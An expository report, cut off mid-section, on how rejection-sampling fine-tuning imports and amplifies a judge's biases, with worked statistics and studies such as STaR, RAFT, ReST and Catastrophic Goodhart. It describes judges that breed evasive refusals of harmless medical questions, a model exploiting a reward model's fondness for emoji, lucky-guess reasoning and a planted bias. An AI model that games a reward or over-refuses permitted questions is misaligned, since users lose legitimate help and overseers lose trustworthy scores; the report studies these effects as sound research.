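# Does training a model on its own judge-approved answers import the judge's biases?

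## How a model is trained on its own judge-approved answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning trains a language model on its own answers. The model produces several answers to each prompt, a judge scores them, and the developers train the model to imitate the ones the judge accepted. The judge may be a person, a fixed rule, a second language model with grading instructions, or a reward model, which is a network trained on human comparisons to give answers a numerical score. Nobody has to write example answers by hand, and the training step is ordinary supervised learning. But every judge makes mistakes, and some of them are systematic. For example, a judge may score long or cautious answers too high. The question for this report is whether the trained model picks up these biases, and whether they grow if developers repeat the procedure on the new model.

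Consider a user who asks how much paracetamol an adult can take in a day and what happens above that amount. The question brushes against overdose, but the leaflet in the packet answers it. Suppose the model writes four answers:

- the correct daily limit, with the warning signs of an overdose;
- the same facts, plus advice on when to call a doctor;
- a limit that is too high, with the same warning signs;
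- an apology, a statement that the model cannot give medical advice, and a suggestion to ask a pharmacist.

A safety judge that rejects any answer mentioning overdose passes only the pharmacist answer. It rejects the answer with the wrong dose, but only because that answer mentions overdose, and it rejects the two good answers for the same reason. The only training example for this question is then an evasive refusal, even though a safe and useful answer was possible.

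### The steps of the loop

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the procedure into stages. Developers pick the prompts and train or choose a judge. They then sample answers from the current model, with enough randomness that the answers differ, and the judge scores each one.

Some developers then keep only the best answer to each prompt, while others keep every answer that scores above a threshold. Keeping the best answer gives one training example per prompt, even when all the candidates are poor. A threshold may give none or dozens, so it changes the mix of questions in the training set as well as the mix of answers. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, sampled 192 solutions to each of 100 counting problems and kept every distinct correct one. About a third of the problems were hard, but they supplied only 595 of the 7,961 solutions in the training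 set.

Fine-tuning on the kept answers makes the model more likely to produce them, word by word, when given the same prompt. The rejected answers are discarded. Developers can stop after one round, or sample new answers from the fine-tuned model and repeat the process. Some continue training the latest model at each round, while others retrain the original model on the newest data. Retraining the original limits overfitting, but it does not remove the judge's influence from earlier rounds, because the newest data comes from the latest model.

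Four papers from 2022 and 2023 are the usual points of reference, though their models are long out of date. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) had a 6-billion-parameter model write out its reasoning for each question, kept the reasoning that ended in the known correct answer, retrained the original model on it, and repeated the process until performance levelled off. For questions the model got wrong, *STaR* gave it the answer and asked for reasoning that led there. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) used a reward model instead of an answer key. It sampled between 8 and 32 answers per prompt, fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring one, and started again with the improved model. Meta used much the same method for the chat version of *Llama 2* (2023), but only the 70-billion-parameter model produced samples, and the smaller models trained on its selected answers. Later versions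 of the chat model added reinforcement learning. *Reinforced Self-Training (ReST) for Language Modeling* (Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues, 2023) worked on machine translation and kept every output that scored above a threshold. Raising the threshold in steps allowed several rounds of training on one batch of samples. A follow-up, *Beyond Human Data* (2023), scored answers only as pass or fail, so it had no use for a rising threshold, and it fine-tuned the base model afresh each time.

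The loop remains in use, often as one stage among several. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for physical-world agents, places it between two stages of reinforcement learning. The model from the first stage writes four candidate solutions per query. Solutions with a good enough final answer are kept, and a clean pretrained checkpoint is trained on them. *MintAct* (2026) describes an agent that operates phones, desktops and websites, and uses a vision-language model as the judge. The judge selected roughly 90,000 recorded task attempts by specialist versions of the agent, and a single general model was then trained on them.

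A safety classifier can also act as the judge. *ThinkSafe* (2026) uses one, Llama-Guard-3, to screen reasoning models' own responses. On harmful prompts, it rejected 12.86% of the responses from the smallest DeepSeek-R1-Distill model, but only 0.16% of those from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The rejection rate limits how much one round of selection can change the mix of answers. A filter that removes 0.16% of the answers, however biased it is, can shift the share of any trait among the rest by at most 0.16 percentage points.

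This kind of loop can also train a judge. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) sampled 15 verdicts on each pair of answers, kept one that agreed with a label they had constructed in advance, and fine-tuned a Llama 3 model on the verdicts they kept. Five rounds raised the model's accuracy on RewardBench, a test of judges, from 75.4% to 88.3%. The judge would learn any systematic error in the constructed labels, and that error would then affect which answers it selects.

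Outsiders can seldom reconstruct this process for a given model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the literature poorly documents how developers choose the prompts, the reward model and the order of the steps.

### What the same score does in other methods

Much of the evidence on judge bias comes from neighbouring methods, in which the judge's score does a different job.

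In best-of-n sampling, the system samples n answers at answer time and shows the user the one the judge scores highest. Rejection sampling selects answers the same way and then fine-tunes the model on them, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains. In the paracetamol case, best-of-n would give the user the pharmacist answer, and switching off the judge would undo the effect. After fine-tuning, the effect remains in the model even without the judge.

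Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the dispreferred one. The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) notes that STaR discards the information in wrong solutions, while a successor called V-STaR pairs them with correct solutions and uses DPO to train a verifier on the pairs. With a biased judge, this extra information is harmful. If the judge prefers the pharmacist answer to the correct dose, DPO pushes the model directly away from the correct dose, whereas rejection-sampling fine-tuning just leaves the correct dose out of the training data.

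Reinforcement learning gives every sample a weight. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the weight is the answer's score minus the average of its group, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the safety judge gives the four paracetamol answers 0, 0, 0 and 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. The pharmacist answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each of the others about −0.6, so training makes two good answers and one bad one less likely. If all four had received the same score, the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. The model generates new answers throughout training, and each update changes the answers that the judge scores next, so a single run resembles many rounds of the filtering loop.

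Chaudhry compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, using the same problems and the same automatic checker. GRPO finished 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points ahead on held-out problems. One round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning hardly changed accuracy when the model answered with its most probable words, and three rounds recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points. The experiment covered one synthetic task and one 4-billion-parameter model, and the checker was accurate, so the result is not direct evidence about bias. It does suggest caution in applying bias measurements from reinforcement learning to filtering, because they probably indicate the direction in which filtering would push a model better than they indicate how far.

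### Noise and bias

Suppose a model has written 200 answers to harmless medical questions, 100 of them direct and 100 evasive. If a judge rejects a quarter of each kind at random, the training set has 75 direct and 75 evasive answers, the same even mix as before. If another judge also keeps 150 answers, but 60 are direct and 90 are evasive, the training set is 60% evasive.

The careless judge's errors are noise, unrelated to any feature of the answer, while the other judge is biased. Both accept 75% of answers overall, so we can't distinguish them by that rate. The mix shifts according to the ratio between a judge's acceptance rates for the two kinds of answer, which is 90 to 60 for the biased judge.

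Noise still lets wrong doses into the training set and discards good answers, and in a small set it can skew the mix by chance. But it averages out as the set grows, and selection still works with a good deal of it. When Dong and colleagues added random numbers to their reward model's scores, RAFT's training stayed close to the noise-free run, while PPO, an older reinforcement-learning algorithm, learned more slowly and reached a lower true reward. Their explanation is that a noisy top pick is sometimes not the best of the 32 candidates but is still much better than the average one. An error that raises or lowers the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount does even less harm, since the top pick depends only on the ranking within that prompt.

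More data does not remove the judge's bias. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu et al., 2025) analyses a simple statistical version of the loop, in which a verifier accepts or rejects synthetic data points and a linear regression is fitted to the accepted ones. The random sampling error shrinks in proportion to the number of points, but the error from the verifier's mistaken assumptions about the truth does not.

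### Three ways for a trait to get in

The clearest case is a judge that directly rewards the trait. In an early run of RAFT, the reward model mistakenly favoured answers containing emoji and the # sign, and the language model soon began inserting both at random. Dong and colleagues noticed because the diversity of the selected answers fell quickly. They report the episode briefly and without figures, but it is hard to think of another reason for a model to do this. Developers also select for traits on purpose. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), on a weather-reporting agent, describes a rule that keeps at most two fully correct attempts per question, preferring those with fewer execution errors, then fewer turns, then shorter responses. Training on such a selection should make a model terser.

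A trait can also become more common because it often occurs alongside something else that the judge rewards. The safety judge in the paracetamol example may give no weight to apologies. But if evasive answers pass more often than direct ones, and most evasive answers open with an apology, apologies will still become more common in the training set. Chaudhry's experiment shows a mild version of this effect. The checker accepted any solution that contained the correct number, wherever it appeared, yet after one round the share of solutions with a separate answer line rose from 77% to between 82% and 85%, presumably because correct solutions had such a line more often. A test that scores the same answer with and without an apology would find no bias in the safety judge, but the trained model would still apologise more.

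Finally, the trait may lie outside what the judge checks. STaR's filter looked only at the final answer, and its commonsense questions had five options, so a guess was right about one time in five whatever the reasoning. One question asked where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel has run home. The model reasoned that squirrels are not small dogs and gave the correct answer, a tree. The filter passes reasoning like this. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling with more randomness produced more right answers with wrong reasoning, and that training on them made the models worse. On arithmetic, the written working became meaningless. To keep out lucky guesses, *Don't lie to your friends* (2025), which trains groups of cooperating models with ReST, first finds sequences of actions that reliably earn a good score and only then chooses an example to train on.

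A judge that cannot detect a trait does not favour it, so its selection need not make the trait more common. The trait can still become more common if the samples come from a model other than the one being trained, such as a larger model or a version of the same model that was given the answer. The judge would then have failed to filter the trait out, but the increase would also happen without a judge.

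### What would show that the judge is responsible

Suppose a model gives evasive answers to 25% of a fixed set of harmless medical questions before training and 40% after. The rise alone doesn't show that the judge caused it, because training a model on its own text also changes it in ways unrelated to anyone's preferences. For example, the third version of Llama 2's chat model, which learned only from samples of the second, got worse at writing rhyming lines. Meta treated this as forgetting and says it fixed the problem by mixing in the best samples from earlier versions.

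The experiment therefore needs a control, which is the same starting model trained in the same way but on answers drawn at random from the same pool. Each prompt needs as many random answers as the judge kept, because a threshold also changes which questions the model practises on. If the control model reaches 30%, then 10 of the 15 points are import, meaning that the judge's selection caused them, and the other 5 are not. To show amplification, the experimenter has to train both models for several rounds and find that the gap between them keeps widening.

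A control can change how we interpret a result. In Chaudhry's experiment, one round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning raised accuracy on randomly sampled solutions from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%. Better formatting, rather than better arithmetic, could explain the entire gain, because a GRPO run that rewarded any explicit final answer, right or wrong, raised accuracy to 60.3%. A control should also use the same training method as the run it checks. In a single GRPO run, random rewards cut accuracy from 67.3% to 47.7% when the model always chose its most probable next word, whereas imitating randomly chosen answers should change a model little.

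A trained model needs an evaluator other than its own judge, because training is meant to raise that judge's score and normally does. When Gulcehre and colleagues had people rate translations, every ReST variant beat the supervised baseline, but the people ranked the variants differently from the reward model. The reward kept rising with further rounds of sampling, while human ratings were highest after one. For *Llama 2*, Meta's reward models might have favoured its own chat model over ChatGPT, so Meta also used GPT-4 to compare them. The lead shrank, though the latest version of Meta's model still won more than 60% of the time.

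A second judge is useful only to the extent that its biases differ from the first's. If GPT-4 and the reward model both give higher scores to longer or more cautious answers, even when those answers are no better, their agreement is little evidence that an answer is good. For these traits, a cruder measure is often safer, such as counting words or apologies, or having a person check whether the answer states the dose.

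## The statistics of one round of selection

Write p(y) for the probability that a model gives the answer y to some prompt, and a(y) for the acceptance rate, the probability that the judge keeps y. An answer enters the training set only if the model writes it and the judge keeps it, so its share of the accepted data is

q(y) = p(y) × a(y) / A

where A is the average acceptance rate over all the model's answers to that prompt. Dividing by A only makes the shares add up to one. If fine-tuning reproduces the accepted data exactly, q also describes the trained model. Real fine-tuning only approximates this, but the exact case is the place to start.

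The formula reweights the answers a model already gives and cannot add new ones. *Phantom Gains* (2026) measured this limit on problems that the starting model rarely or never solved. Training the model on its own filtered solutions brought 0 to 2 of these problems within reach, while training it on a stronger model's solutions brought 8 to 11.

Reinforcement learning can lead to the same q. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025) explain in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* that q is the best outcome of a reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is the logarithm of the acceptance rate and a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. They show that this also covers thresholds and best-of-n. In theory, then, results from reinforcement learning with such a penalty are relevant to filtering, provided the reward is put on the same scale.

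### The odds of a trait

Divide the answers into those that have some trait and those that lack it. The odds of the trait are its share divided by the share of everything else, so a share of 20% means odds of 0.25. Adding up the formula over each group gives

odds after = odds before × (acceptance rate with the trait / acceptance rate without it)

If the judge's errors are unrelated to the trait, answers with and without the trait are accepted at the same rate, and the share of answers with the trait doesn't change, however many errors the judge makes. A bias toward or against the trait multiplies the odds that an answer has it by the ratio of the two acceptance rates.

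Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a harmless medical question are evasive refusals and 80% are direct and safe. The judge accepts 95% of the refusals and 70% of the direct answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it keeps 190 refusals and 560 direct answers, so refusals rise to 25.3% of the total and their odds increase by a factor of about 1.36 (95/70). A judge that accepted 9.5% and 7% would produce the same shift but keep a tenth as many answers. If the developers ran a second round with the same acceptance rates, the odds would increase by the same factor again.

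Tightening a threshold usually raises the ratio, even when the judge's bias stays the same. Suppose the judge's scores for refusals and for direct answers are normally distributed with the same spread. Acceptance rates of 95% for refusals and 70% for direct answers then imply that refusals score about 1.1 standard deviations higher on average. If the developers raise the threshold until only 10% of direct answers pass, about 44% of refusals still pass, and refusals become 52% of the training set.

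For traits that come in degrees, such as length, there is a more general version:

change in the trait's average = covariance of acceptance rate and trait / A

Biologists call this the Price equation, with number of offspring in place of acceptance rate. In the refusal example the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.95 − 0.70) = 0.04, and dividing by the average acceptance rate of 0.75 gives the same rise of 5.3 percentage points. The factor 0.2 × 0.8 is the variance of the trait, which is zero if all or none of the answers have the trait, so selection cannot change the trait's frequency in those cases.

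The judge's scores also have to vary. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that barely separates a language model's likely answers trains that model very slowly, even if it ranks the answers perfectly. The proof concerns policy-gradient reinforcement learning and doesn't carry over to best-of-n, where only the ranking counts. But they also show that the same reward model can separate one language model's answers well and another's poorly, which matters for any method. An auditor who wants to predict a shift should measure acceptance rates on answers from the model the developers are about to train.

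### Traits the judge ignores

The covariance includes any association between a trait and acceptance, whatever its cause. Suppose half of a model's answers are good, and the judge accepts 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones without regard to layout. Suppose also that 60% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones contain a numbered list. Then the judge accepts 66% of the answers with lists and 54% of those without, and the share of answers with lists rises from 50% before selection to 55% after.

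This judge neither rewards nor penalizes lists, and lists don't make the answers any better. The increase in lists still counts as import, because the same number of randomly drawn answers would have left their share at 50%. A better judge wouldn't prevent it, since even one that accepted every good answer and no bad ones would raise the share to 60%.

An auditor can tell this apart from a bias by comparing accepted and rejected answers of equal quality. In this example, 60% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones contain a list, both before and after selection. If accepted answers still have more lists than rejected ones of the same quality, the judge favours lists or something else that goes with them. If the difference disappears, lists became more common because better answers contain them more often. The auditor needs a measure of quality that doesn't come from the judge, which is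 often hard to get.

### Picking the best of n

In best-of-n selection, an answer's chance of being selected depends on the other candidates. In the extreme case, the judge ranks any refusal above any direct answer, so the winner is direct only if all n candidates are. If 20% of answers are refusals, this happens with probability 0.8 to the power n, so refusals make up 59% of the winners at n = 4 and 97% at n = 16.

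The milder judge from the threshold example, which scores refusals about 1.1 standard deviations higher, still has a large effect.

| How the judge selects | Refusals after one round, from 20% |
| --- | --- |
| Accepts 95% of refusals and 70% of direct answers | 25% |
| Same scores, threshold passes 10% of direct answers | 52% |
| Same scores, best of 4 | 40% |
| Same scores, best of 16 | 60% |
| Always prefers a refusal, best of 4 | 59% |
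| Always prefers a refusal, best of 16 | 97% |

When users pick one of K generated images, one round of selection can multiply an image's probability by at most K (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*). The same limit applies to text, so if 1% of a model's answers are refusals, best-of-4 selection can raise that share to at most 4%.

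A judge can also favour a trait at large n without scoring it higher on average. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one. If scores are normally distributed, incorrect answers win at large enough n when their scores are more widely spread, even if their average is lower. The same argument applies to any trait. Suppose refusals and direct answers have the same average score, but the refusals' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely, perhaps because the judge scores them inconsistently. Best-of-16 then raises the share of refusals from 20% to 37%, a bias that an audit comparing average scores would not detect.

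Researchers commonly report how far best-of-n moves a model as a KL divergence. This is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, averaged over the new distribution. The usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

which gives 0.64 at n = 4 and 1.84 at n = 16. It comes from looking at ranks. If no two answers tie, the percentile rank u of a random answer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the winner's rank has density n × u^(n−1). The average logarithm of that density over the winners is the formula.

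Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the true divergence. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2 (about 0.69), while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The true divergence is also below the formula's value for the judge that always prefers refusals, if it chooses at random among refusals. In that case, it is 0.36 at n = 4 and 1.44 at n = 16.

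The formula is nearly exact when every answer is so improbable that n samples rarely contain a repeat. This is usually true of long explanations, but not of a stock refusal that the model produces word for word one time in twenty, at least at n = 16. Even a correct divergence doesn't show which trait has changed. Here, a divergence of only 0.36 corresponds to a near-tripling of refusals.

### How much of the winning score is error

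The highest score also tends to be too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when someone picks the option with the highest estimated value, its true value is on average lower than the estimate. This happens even if every estimate is unbiased, because an option is more likely to be picked when its error is positive. If three options are all worth zero and their estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85.

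The disappointment shrinks when the options really differ, though less than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) raised the figure for disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 when options are one standard deviation apart. Statisticians also call the effect the winner's curse.

For best-of-n, suppose the quality of a model's answers is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's score is quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score averages 2.50 above the mean. Half of that, 1.25, comes from higher quality and half from error. At n = 4 the winning score averages 1.46 above the mean,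 and again half of that comes from error.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule that quality's share of the apparent gain equals its share of the variance in scores. They call the gap between the apparent gain and the gain in quality regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Under these assumptions, harder selection wastes effort but never lowers quality. In their experiments quality rose and then fell, so other kinds of error must also have been present.

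The effect on the trained model depends on what the error consists of. If it is pure noise, the winners have nothing in common except higher quality, and a model trained on them improves by 1.25, half the gain in score. But if half of the error's variance comes from a preference for length, and length is unrelated to quality, the winners at n = 16 are 0.88 standard deviations longer than the average answer. When a trait and the score are jointly normal, the trait shifts by 1.77 times their correlation, measured in standard deviations. Even a correlation of 0.1, which an audit could easily miss, shifts the trait by 0.18 standard deviations.

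*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the curse in systems where a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a rewrite if it scores better on a small set of questions. The model's weights never change, so the experiments isolate selection from training. The final score was 13 to 20 percentage points above accuracy on held-out questions when the set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points above when it had 256. Hu and Tang also predicted the overstatement using a normal model similar to the one above. The prediction averaged 9.0 points for rewrites accepted in the first generation using 16 questions, and the observed overstatement averaged 9.1, though the prediction was off by several points in individual settings.

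More questions help here because the error is mostly sampling noise, but they would not help if the judge were wrong about a whole class of answers. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case in which a predictive model is accurate on the available data, which come from a randomised trial, yet the treatment it ranks highest achieves nothing. The model is wrong only where data are sparse, and its top-ranked treatment is one of those sparse cases. Similarly, a judge's accuracy on typical answers is weak evidence of its accuracy on the answers it selects.

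### Rare, very large errors

The half-and-half result depends on normally distributed errors, in which extreme values are very rare. A judge might instead measure quality perfectly for 99% of answers but give the other 1% huge bonuses of random size, which outweigh any difference in quality. The winner is then the best of the candidates if none has a bonus, and otherwise an answer of average quality. The expected quality of the winner is 0.99 at n = 4, 1.50 at n = 16, 0.92 at n = 100 and practically zero at n = 1,000. If a particular phrase triggers the bonus, the share of answers containing it rises from 1% before selection to 15% among winners at n = 16 and 63% at n = 100.

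In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version for a judge that accepts every answer scoring above a threshold. If the judge's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are not especially rare, and quality has much thinner tails, then the average quality of accepted answers falls back to the average for unfiltered answers as the threshold rises without limit. This happens because a very high score then almost always comes from a huge error. If the error has thin tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead rises without limit. Both results require the error to be independent of quality, which Kwa et al. concede is probably untrue in practice.

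They also looked at real reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed, and so were a smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. Both reward models are old, and thin-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are thin-tailed. Still, the theorem describes a limit, and a developer who keeps the best of 4 or 16 answers is far from it. For filtering at that scale, the ordinary bias in the table above seems the bigger worry. A judge that gives only pass or fail cannot have this problem in its extreme form, because its errors can't be larger than the gap between pass and fail.

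### Selection across prompts

A threshold also changes the mix of prompts in the training set, since each prompt contributes answers in proportion to its average acceptance rate. If each answer to a prompt has a 10% chance of passing, the prompt drops out of the training set 66% of the time with 4 samples and 19% with 16.

In mathematics, rejection sampling removes many hard problems from the training data. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular set of GPT-3.5's solutions to training problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. In that set, 51.1% of the hardest problems had no accepted solution. The hardest level was the largest in the original collection but supplied only 10.5% of the accepted solutions. Models can solve most hard problems with enough attempts. On a sample of MATH test problems, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 90% at least once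 when given more than 100 attempts at each.

Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, found the same pattern when a model that reads images filtered its own solutions to visual mathematics problems. The original problems were spread evenly over five difficulty levels, but after filtering, the easiest level made up 51.1% of the data and the hardest was almost absent. The accepted solutions averaged 277 tokens, compared with 395 in the original data, though part of that gap may reflect who wrote them. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) reports the same shifts toward easier problems and shorter solutions for text. Some developers drop hard prompts on purpose. The pipeline in *EmbodiedMind* (2026) excludes any task on which no sample succeeds, to avoid training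 a model early on tasks far beyond its ability.

These filters checked answers against a key, so they removed hard questions. A biased judge can remove a topic, or leave it in with only one kind of answer. Suppose a safety judge rejects every direct answer to questions about overdoses and accepts every refusal. If the model refuses 20% of the time and writes four answers per question, 41% of these questions drop out. The other 59% stay, and every training answer to them is a refusal.

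Changes in the topic mix can also obscure how selection affects a trait. Suppose half the prompts are about cooking, where 4% of answers are refusals, and half are about medicine, where 36% are. A judge accepts 90% of cooking answers and 30% of medical ones, whether or not they are refusals. Refusals fall from 20% of the samples to 12% of the training set, only because medicine has shrunk to a quarter of the data. A model that fitted this data exactly would refuse each question as often as before. Measuring the effect of selection on a trait therefore requires comparing answers to the same prompts.

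### When the fit is not exact

*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) gives the standard argument for an exact fit. Fine-tuning on accepted answers minimises the cross-entropy between the model and the reweighted distribution, a measure of mismatch that is lowest when the two are identical. The match is perfect if the model can represent any distribution, as Ferbach and colleagues assume. An actual run makes only a few passes over a limited sample, so the fit may not be exact.

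Stopping early leaves the model somewhere between p and q. If it goes halfway in the refusal example, refusals reach 22.7% instead of 25.3%. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that fine-tuning on accepted answers maximises a lower bound on the model's average acceptance rate. The bound equals the true rate at the starting model, so the first small steps go in the same direction as reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, though the two methods can diverge later.

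Chance matters in small training sets. With 750 accepted answers to separate prompts, the share of refusals has a standard error of about 1.6 points around the expected 25.3%. With 100 answers, the standard error is 4.3 points, almost as large as the shift, so a single small run might show no imported bias or twice as much as expected.

The full Price equation has a second term for how offspring differ from their parents. Its counterpart here is the difference between the accepted answers and what the trained model writes for the same prompts. A control run on randomly drawn answers estimates the part of this difference that would arise with any training data. Another part depends on which answers the judge accepted. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so learning to refuse questions about overdoses may also make it refuse questions about vitamins, even if the judge never evaluated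 answers to them. The formula for q omits this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

The effect also depends on how a developer samples from the finished model. If the model refuses a question 45% of the time, the ratio of 95 to 70 raises this to 53%. A user who gets randomly sampled answers would hardly notice. But if the system always chooses the most probable next word, and the first word determines whether the answer is a refusal, the model goes from never refusing this question to always refusing it.

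## What repeated rounds do to a bias

The judge in the earlier example accepts 95% of evasive refusals and 70% of direct answers. If those rates hold in every round, each round multiplies the odds of a refusal by 95/70, about 1.357. Refusals start at 20% of the answers and reach 54% after five rounds, 84% after ten and 99% after twenty. They grow fastest around the halfway point, by 7 to 8 percentage points a round, because the answers then vary most, which gives selection its largest effect. Refusals that start at 1% take about 15 rounds to reach half.

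Best-of-n selection is quicker. If the judge ranks answers the same way every time, two rounds of best-of-4 select as hard as one round of best-of-16, because the second-round winner is the best of four answers that are each typical of the best of four from the original model. Five rounds are equivalent to best-of-1,024. At that strength, rare but very large errors matter. With the judge that gives 1% of answers a huge bonus, quality rises to 1.50 standard deviations above the original average after two rounds of best-of-4, then falls to 1.2 after three, 0.2 after four, and practically zero after five. A developer who checked the model only after the first two rounds would miss this decline.

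These calculations assume a judge that never changes, no other training data, and fine-tuning that reproduces the accepted answers exactly. The outcome depends heavily on all three.

### One fixed judge

Ferbach and colleagues analyse a loop in which the model offers K candidates, a user or a judge picks one, and the next model learns from the picks. The chance of picking a candidate is proportional to e^r, where r is its score. When K is very large, a round multiplies each answer's probability by e^r and rescales the total to one. After t rounds,

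p_t(y) ∝ p_0(y) × e^(t × r(y))

where p_0 is the starting model. As with a single round, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty for moving away from p_0 leads to the same result, here with a penalty weight of 1/t. Ten rounds of selection therefore take the model to the same place as one reinforcement-learning run with a penalty weight of 0.1. For a filter with constant acceptance rates, r is again the logarithm of the acceptance rate.

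Ferbach et al. prove that the average of e^r rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, and that the variance shrinks to zero. In the long run, only the highest-scoring answers that the starting model could produce remain. If several tie for the top score, they keep their original relative frequencies. The size of the judge's bias affects how long this takes but not the end result.

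Real judges are less consistent, and people disagree. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) allows for both. It finds that the loop still converges, but that a small change in the scores can completely change where it ends up. For example, two answers with exactly equal scores would coexist forever, but a tiny bonus for one would eventually eliminate the other. Any bias in the judge, however small, can therefore affect the result if the loop runs long enough.

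The effect on true quality depends on how the judge's errors relate to it. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) suppose that a fraction of the choices follow a wrong reward instead of the true one. They model malicious users, but the mathematics also applies to a judge that is partly mistaken. The true reward is guaranteed to keep rising if the two rewards are positively correlated across the model's answers, but not if they are negatively correlated. A preference for refusals probably correlates positively with quality on requests for dangerous instructions and negatively with quality on questions about paracetamol, so the same judge could improve the model on the first set of prompts and make it worse on the second.

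The collapse onto one kind of answer also requires the same judge throughout. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that picks at random between two scorers with different favourites. If each scorer gives low scores to the other's favourites, both kinds of answer survive, roughly in proportion to how often the loop uses each scorer. The original mix of answers is still lost. Retraining the judge can also slow a bias's growth. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a planted bias grew quickly in the early rounds of reinforcement learning but much more slowly by the fifth, because by then both answers in many of the reward model's training pairs showed the bias.

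Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, an image generator produced 50,000 pictures, and the researchers used a classifier's score to select 2,500 of them for retraining. When the score was the probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator collapsed to aeroplanes, as expected. In a second run, the score was the classifier's confidence in the class it rated most likely. This score doesn't target a particular class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the class frequencies grew steadily more unequal. The comparison run added real photographs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of selection from the effect of retraining a generator on its own pictures.

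### Mixing in other data

With two real photographs for every generated one, the ten classes stayed about equally common, while the average confidence rose and then levelled off. Ferbach et al. also show theoretically that if the fixed data make up more than 1 − 1/K of each round's training set, where K is the number of candidates, the model's KL divergence from the starting distribution stays bounded however many rounds follow. This threshold is half the data with two candidates and three quarters with four. Above the same threshold, Zhao and colleagues prove that the loop has a single end point and that small changes in the scores move it only slightly.

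Much smaller amounts can help. Suppose developers add some of the original model's unfiltered answers, 20% of which are refusals, to each round's accepted answers. The refusal example then gives these results:

| Original answers in each round's data | Refusals after 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54% | 84% | 100% |
| 10% | 45% | 62% | 72% |
| 20% | 38% | 46% | 50% |
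| 50% | 26% | 26% | 26% |

Even 10% of original data puts a ceiling on the bias, though a high one.

The content of the added data also matters. If the data consists of direct answers written by people and contains no refusals, the model's refusals disappear once it exceeds about 26% of the training set, because the dilution outweighs the judge's preference. When it makes up only 10% of the set, refusals still climb to 62%. Wei and Zhang likewise show that adding real data is not enough by itself to protect a loop from selection that favors lower-quality outputs.

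### When a pass-or-fail filter has no more to remove

The figure of 54% after five rounds assumes that a judge that accepts 70% of direct answers is inconsistent, passing any given one seven times out of ten. But the judge may instead be consistent, always passing the same 70% and always rejecting the other 30%. If fine-tuning were exact, a consistent judge would change the refusal rate only in the first round. Every answer in the second round would be one that it passes, so refusals would stay at 25.3% from then on.

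The bias would remain in the model, but it would not grow. Best-of-n, by contrast, keeps selecting, because it compares answers with each other and there is usually a better one to find. A threshold that rises each round also keeps selecting.

A language model, however, writes new answers each round instead of only repeating the texts it learned from, and the judge again rejects some of them. Yi and colleagues show this with their regression model, which predicts an output as a weighted sum of inputs. They first estimate the weights from a small real dataset, then generate each round's data from the latest estimate, plus random noise. The verifier uses its own weights, which they call its "knowledge center", and accepts an output close enough to what those weights predict. The verifier's bias is the distance from this centre to the true weights.

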